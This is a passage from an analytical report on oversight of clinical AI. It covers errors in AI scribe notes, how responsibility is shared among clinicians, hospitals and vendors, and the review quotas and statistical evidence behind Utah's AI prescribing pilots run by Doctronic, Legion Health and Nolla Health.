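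Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. A third left out a consultant's instruction for the patient to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. In a fourth case, the text recorded a doctor telling a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

Under NHS guidance, a clinician should have checked each of these texts before using it. Patients were often the ones who noticed the errors, so clinicians either skipped the check or missed the errors when they checked. A hospital can look for skipped checks by searching its software logs for notes approved within seconds. If clinicians read the text and still missed the error, the hospital needs to change the software or the way they check.

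The examples can't show how often sign-off fails. The report gives no total number of notes, and errors that clinicians corrected would never have reached a patient. The report probably also misses many errors that patients couldn't recognise, particularly omissions.

The findings therefore refute only the strongest claim about the safeguard, that clinician review stops serious errors from reaching patients. This still matters because the NHS leaflets cite that review to reassure patients. Guillaud (2026) reports in *La transcription automatique en ses limites* that Healthwatch has called for a proper system to report and correct errors. The article also cites Charlotte Blease, a researcher at Uppsala University, who says errors are more likely when several people are talking, the patient's history is complex or the patient speaks limited English. An audit could sensibly sample these kinds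 of consultation separately.

### Who is responsible for a missed error?

One reason to hold the signing clinician responsible for a note is that they were usually at the visit and may be the only person who knows what the patient meant. They can also correct the note before anyone acts on it. If clinicians could blame the software for a note's contents, their signature would give the next doctor little assurance. Clear responsibility also gives clinicians a reason to read the note carefully.

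NHS England makes the user "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of what enters the record. New Zealand's medical council, quoted by Atiku, says that a doctor's registration cannot be transferred to an AI system. Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) presents the view of Tim Cooper, a GP and clinical director at the scribe vendor Heidi, that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically, not regulation. Training may well help, but this view is convenient for a vendor because it leaves customers to fix the problem.

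The case for sharing responsibility is that clinicians don't choose the model, write its instructions or decide how many patients they see in a morning. If an update makes an AI scribe leave out allergies more often, each doctor sees only a few of the affected notes, while the vendor and the hospital can compare thousands. The Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors in legal matters, argues that doctors should not automatically be liable when somebody else's tool contributes to harm, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*.

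The National Commission reached a similar conclusion in its final report, published on 10 September 2026. HTN reports that the Commission recommended a "shared-responsibility model" and contracts that state which risk controls the manufacturer and the healthcare provider must each maintain. The aim is to avoid leaving frontline staff with full responsibility once a product is in use. Patient Safety Learning reports that some respondents to the Commission's earlier call for evidence wanted the healthcare provider to be liable and others the manufacturer, while many favoured dividing liability according to the circumstances.

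Part of this dispute comes from confusing professional responsibility with financial liability. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, says clinicians should always check AI results before making a clinical decision. But it expects patients to sue the NHS organisation far more often than the developer, and its schemes cover negligence claims that involve AI. A hospital doctor could therefore answer to a professional regulator for signing AI-written text carelessly while the NHS pays the compensation. The hospital can try to recover money from the vendor, but whether it succeeds may depend on their contract.

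Responsibility is also unsettled in the US. Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn* reports experts' concerns that the parties may blame one another, and that existing contracts may already have moved liability between them. Michelle Mello, a law professor at Stanford, thinks courts can resolve these questions but expects the early decisions to be slow and inconsistent. The Pieces settlement shows that vendors can face legal action, but it concerned advertised accuracy, not an injured patient.

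The two positions are closer than they sound if responsibility depends on who could reasonably have prevented the error. A doctor who signs a note with an obvious blank, as some did in the dictation study by Zhou and colleagues, has little excuse. It is harder to blame only the doctor for a wrongly expanded abbreviation, which clinicians often miss and the hospital could have prevented by changing the software.

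Sharing responsibility is also risky, because a doctor who knows the hospital audits notes may read them less carefully, while the hospital assumes the doctor has read everything. A contract can reduce this risk by requiring the doctor to correct the note, the hospital to audit a random sample and provide time for review, and the vendor to announce model changes and fix recurring faults.

Evidence of who did what will matter if a patient is harmed. NHS Resolution advises organisations to record which version of a tool was in use, how they monitored it for deterioration, what thresholds they set and how clinicians considered its output. For an AI scribe, this is another reason to keep the draft as well as the signed note.

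## When can review of every case give way to a sample?

A hospital can stop checking every case once it has good evidence that serious errors are too rare to justify the work. Under staged review, people approve every case at first, then check cases afterwards or check only some of them once set conditions are met. The clearest public examples are in Utah, which lets a few companies use AI to prescribe medicines under supervision. Utah's agreements cover treatment decisions, not the wording of notes, and they require too few cases to rule out error rates that would worry many hospitals.

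### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily set aside a state rule for one company to gather evidence on whether the rule should change. Its first prescribing agreement was with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The system checks the patient's identity and pharmacy records, asks about side effects and other medicines, and recommends a renewal or escalates the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

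Published accounts of the review schedule differ, so the best guide is the contract that the parties signed in October 2025, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. It sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
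3. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample, which would be a much weaker check. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* applies the quota of 250 to each class of drug. The signed contract doesn't divide the quota this way, but the state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to phase two separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group and with the state's approval.

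Doctronic was still in phase one in August 2026. The pilot's first year was due to end that October, and any extension needs a new decision from the state.

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians judged 69% of these escalations appropriate and the rest overcautious.

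| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Renewal recommended, first physician agreed | 66 |
| Renewal recommended, only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| Renewal recommended, neither agreed | 2 |
| Escalated appropriately | 19 |
| Escalated unnecessarily | 9 |

These results are encouraging, but the review process made 97% agreement easier to reach. The second physician saw only the cases the first had objected to, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If two physicians each approved a random 91% of renewals, 99% of renewals would have at least one approval.

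The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician might not have known anything was missing, much like a reviewer who reads a note without the transcript. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small and reports that the state has begun an independent review.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident by about three months. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst.

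#### Legion Health and Nolla Health

Another company, Legion Health, renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. Unlike Doctronic's, its agreement has numerical pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce requires over 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000.

In October 2026 Utah went further and let Nolla Health's AI issue new prescriptions. The system can diagnose mild acne in adults and prescribe a few topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

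The state's own description of pilots like Nolla's is stricter in places. At first, two physicians must approve each prescription. To move on, a company needs at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops (conditions that must block the AI, such as pregnancy) "across hundreds of cases". The last stage has monthly audits of at least 10% of cases, not a weekly sample.

| Pilot | Approval before issue | Later review of every case | After that |
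|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% a month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla Health, as Bruce describes it | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample |

### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision because someone has to consider the dose, side effects and new drug interactions, and whether the medicine still works. Patients who keep refilling without that assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety.

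The state refused the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that the AI must ask about the same things a physician would, and that the state had no financial interest in the outcome. They invited the board to examine the pilot's data with them.

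This answer is good for phase one but weak for the later phases, because the pilot's purpose is to find out whether physicians can stop approving every renewal. Two weeks later, the state partly conceded the board's clinical point. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepts that pharmacy records can leave out recent laboratory results, new diagnoses and a doctor's decision to stop a drug, and that these gaps matter most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic treats.

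The office still decided against requiring access to the patient's full record. It argued mainly that many ordinary refills involve no more information than this, since a busy clinic may approve them from a queue with little individual review. A strict requirement would also exclude many of the patients who might benefit most, and about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video visit, and note why others decline.

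Outside criticism seems to have improved the pilot. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted that there were no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing results. The state has since started an independent evaluation, published results and set up a working group with the board. It has also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, including flecainide, a heart-rhythm medicine that members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had questioned.

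### What the quotas can show

Even if reviewers find no errors in the early stages, the true error rate could still be fairly high. The table applies the exact form of the rule of three to Utah's quotas.

| Cases with no serious errors found | Upper limit on the true rate | Upper limit if reviewers catch 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
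| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.4% |

Finding no serious errors in Nolla's first 100 patients would therefore be compatible with a serious error in 3 of every 100 later prescriptions. That rate may be acceptable for an acne gel, but it would not be for a blood thinner.

The limits are also valid only if the cases are unrelated. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many users return right away for a second or third prescription, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 patients. If the AI makes an error about a patient's kidney disease, it may repeat that error in all of the patient's renewals. The original contract avoided most of this problem by counting patients, but the revised rule counts prescriptions.

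The revised rule is much better for rare but dangerous groups of drugs. Under a single quota for all drugs, such a group could have moved to lighter review almost untested. If 2% of renewals were for blood thinners, the first 250 would include about five, and five cases without errors are compatible with an error rate of up to 45%. With 250 error-free cases in each group, the upper limit for blood thinners is 1.2%, the same as for allergy tablets.

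The monthly samples are even weaker. If 1% of cases contain a serious error, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one. A company with 1,000 renewals a month that reviewed the minimum 5% would read 50, and that sample would have about a 40% chance of including one.

### When is the evidence sufficient?

#### An absolute limit on serious errors

The simplest test is whether the rate of serious errors is below a fixed limit, such as 1%. This test doesn't depend on how well anyone else performs, and the hospital can calculate in advance how many cases it must review without finding a serious error.

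"Zero missed hard stops" is a test of this kind, but a sample may contain too few hard stops to make it demanding. If 5% of patients have a condition that should block the AI, 500 cases include only about 25 such patients. Even if the AI stops correctly for all 25, it could still be missing up to 11% of hard stops. A company could test far more hard stops by adding simulated patients.

#### No worse than clinicians

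Clinicians make mistakes too, so it seems unfair to hold software to a higher standard. Utah uses a version of this comparison. In *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical board, officials reported that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

An AI can agree with physicians as often as they agree with each other and still be less safe. Two physicians disagreeing about whether to wait for a routine blood test counts the same as a physician disagreeing with an AI that has missed internal bleeding. The test is also easier to pass when physicians rarely agree, which tends to happen in the hardest cases.

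In a proper comparison, reviewers would count serious errors in both groups without knowing which cases came from the AI. If the true rate of serious errors were 2% in both groups, a hospital would have to review about 2,400 cases from each to have an 80% chance of showing that the AI's rate was at most one percentage point higher.

The choice of clinicians for comparison also matters. In its memorandum, the office compares Doctronic with emergency doctors and pharmacists who prescribe or refill without the full record, but acknowledges that these clinicians can often see and talk to the patient. For notes, the natural comparison is with what the same doctors write unaided. The model's unedited drafts in the San Francisco study of discharge summaries would have failed that comparison.

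#### Agreement with reviewers

Measuring agreement takes little extra work, because the reviewers already read every case. To exceed 98% agreement on 250 requests, Legion can have at most four disagreements. If the physicians' true rejection rate is 4%, Legion has only a 3% chance of passing. That chance rises to 44% if the rejection rate is 2%, and to 89% if it is 1%. The quota can therefore be used to distinguish a good system from a mediocre one fairly well, provided that the reviewers are paying attention.

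Agreement between reviewers and the model goes up when reviewers don't read carefully. A physician who approves everything without reading it agrees with the model every time, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, also raises agreement. Planted errors are the best protection, because approvals from a reviewer who misses them can't be used as evidence that the system is safe.

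The definition of agreement also has to be fixed before the results arrive. Doctronic's 91% would fail both Legion's pass mark and the 95% the state asks of pilots like Nolla's, while its 97% would pass the state's mark. Neither figure counts as a pass or a failure for Doctronic, because its contract lists agreement as a measure but sets no pass mark.

#### Expected harm against review cost

None of these tests explains why the limit should be 1% and not 0.1%. For that, a hospital has to compare the harm that review prevents with what review costs. Let

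- *p* be the share of documents with a serious error,
- *s* the chance that a reviewer catches the error in time,
- *h* the average cost of the harm if nobody catches it,
- *t* the reviewer's time per document, in hours, and
- *w* the cost of an hour of that time.

Checking one document costs *tw* and prevents harm worth *psh* on average. Checking is worthwhile if *psh* > *tw*, or

*p* > *tw* / (*sh*)

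Suppose a check takes six minutes at $100 an hour, so *tw* is $10, and reviewers catch half of serious errors. The table shows the error rate at which checking every document breaks even. It also shows how many documents the same reviewers would have to check without finding a serious error to give 95% confidence that the true rate is below that level.

| Average harm per uncorrected error | Break-even error rate | Clean documents needed |
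|---|---|---|
| $500 | 4% | 149 |
| $2,000 | 1% | 598 |
| $20,000 | 0.1% | 5,990 |

The harm figures are invented, and *h* is by far the hardest quantity to estimate, so a hospital should try a range of values. Even so, the table shows why one quota can't suit every kind of case. Five hundred clean cases are more than enough in the first row but far too few in the last.

For AI scribes, the calculation favours continued review of every draft. At UC Davis, physicians found a serious error in 5.3% of the drafts they assessed. At that rate, a $10 check that catches half of these errors pays for itself if an uncorrected error does more than about $380 of harm on average.

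The formula has an odd consequence for sampling. If the hospital checks a random share *q* of its documents, the average cost per document, counting both harm and review, is

*ph* + *q*(*tw* − *psh*)

This changes in a straight line with *q*, so it is always lowest when the hospital checks every case or none. A random sample is therefore never the best way to correct errors, but it lets the hospital find out whether *p* has changed, a benefit the formula leaves out. Once full review stops being worthwhile, the sample should be as large as the hospital needs to detect a deterioration.

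The formula can also be misused. If tired reviewers catch only 10% of errors, the break-even rate in the middle row rises from 1% to 5%, and dropping review looks sensible even though the text is no safer. The hospital should first try to improve the reviewing, for instance by giving reviewers more time.

### A rule for clinical text

Clinicians generally have to approve every note regardless of audit results, so for now a hospital can't replace sign-off with a sample. It can reduce checks by a second person, such as those made during the first months of a new AI scribe. Utah's pilots, and the criticism of them, suggest what a sound rule for moving to a sample would contain.

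Before it sees any results, the hospital should write down the maximum acceptable rate of serious errors, what counts as a serious error, how many notes reviewers will read and what happens if the scribe fails. Utah's office sensibly doesn't let a company advance if it misses a benchmark, however long it has been running. Reaching 250 cases should never be enough by itself to advance.

The reviewers should be independent of the vendor, and ideally of the department that wants the tool. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Utah's contract with Nolla, provides for state-vetted outside auditors. A hospital could ask clinicians from another site to review the notes. Reviewers should record their verdict on each note before seeing anyone else's.

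#### High-risk cases

High-risk cases need their own limits, and some should stay under full review indefinitely. Utah's memorandum proposes such limits for particular drugs. Before renewing a blood thinner, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery, and send the case to a physician if any answer was worrying. The patient would also need recent laboratory results, a physician visit at about 90 days and a physician's review twice a year after that. The proposal would ban AI from renewing short courses of steroids.

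In a hospital, the equivalent group might be notes that start or change a blood thinner, insulin or chemotherapy. If an uncorrected error in one of these notes does $20,000 of harm on average, the hospital would need nearly 6,000 error-free notes before a second check stopped being worthwhile. Most hospitals would do better to keep checking every note in this group and relax full review only for routine follow-ups.

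#### Returning to full review

In pilots like Nolla's, a severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and the company must then return to physician review of every case. This is a good rule for such events, but a slow rise in errors that nobody reports would not trigger it.

The hospital needs a rule for when the results of its regular sample should trigger a return to full review. Suppose it has accepted a serious error rate of 1% of notes, reads 100 random notes a month, and returns to full review if three or more contain a serious error. If the rate stays at 1%, chance alone will trigger full review in 8% of months, or about once a year. If the rate rises to 3%, the chance each month is 58%, and at 5% it is 88%. One unnecessary return to full review a year is reasonable if it allows the hospital to catch a large deterioration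 within a month or two.

A change to the model should also restart the count, because the clean cases came from the earlier version. In a commentary described by TechTarget, Stanford law professor Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which vendors alter a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic may soon make such a change. Its other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians considered 31% of escalations overcautious. A less cautious system will probably also approve some renewals that it should escalate. The signed contract doesn't require a retuned system to return to phase one.

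Finally, the hospital has to be able to follow its own rule. If it has kept only two of the 17 reviewers needed to check all 20,000 notes a month, it will have to turn off drafting for most of its clinics until the scribe passes again.
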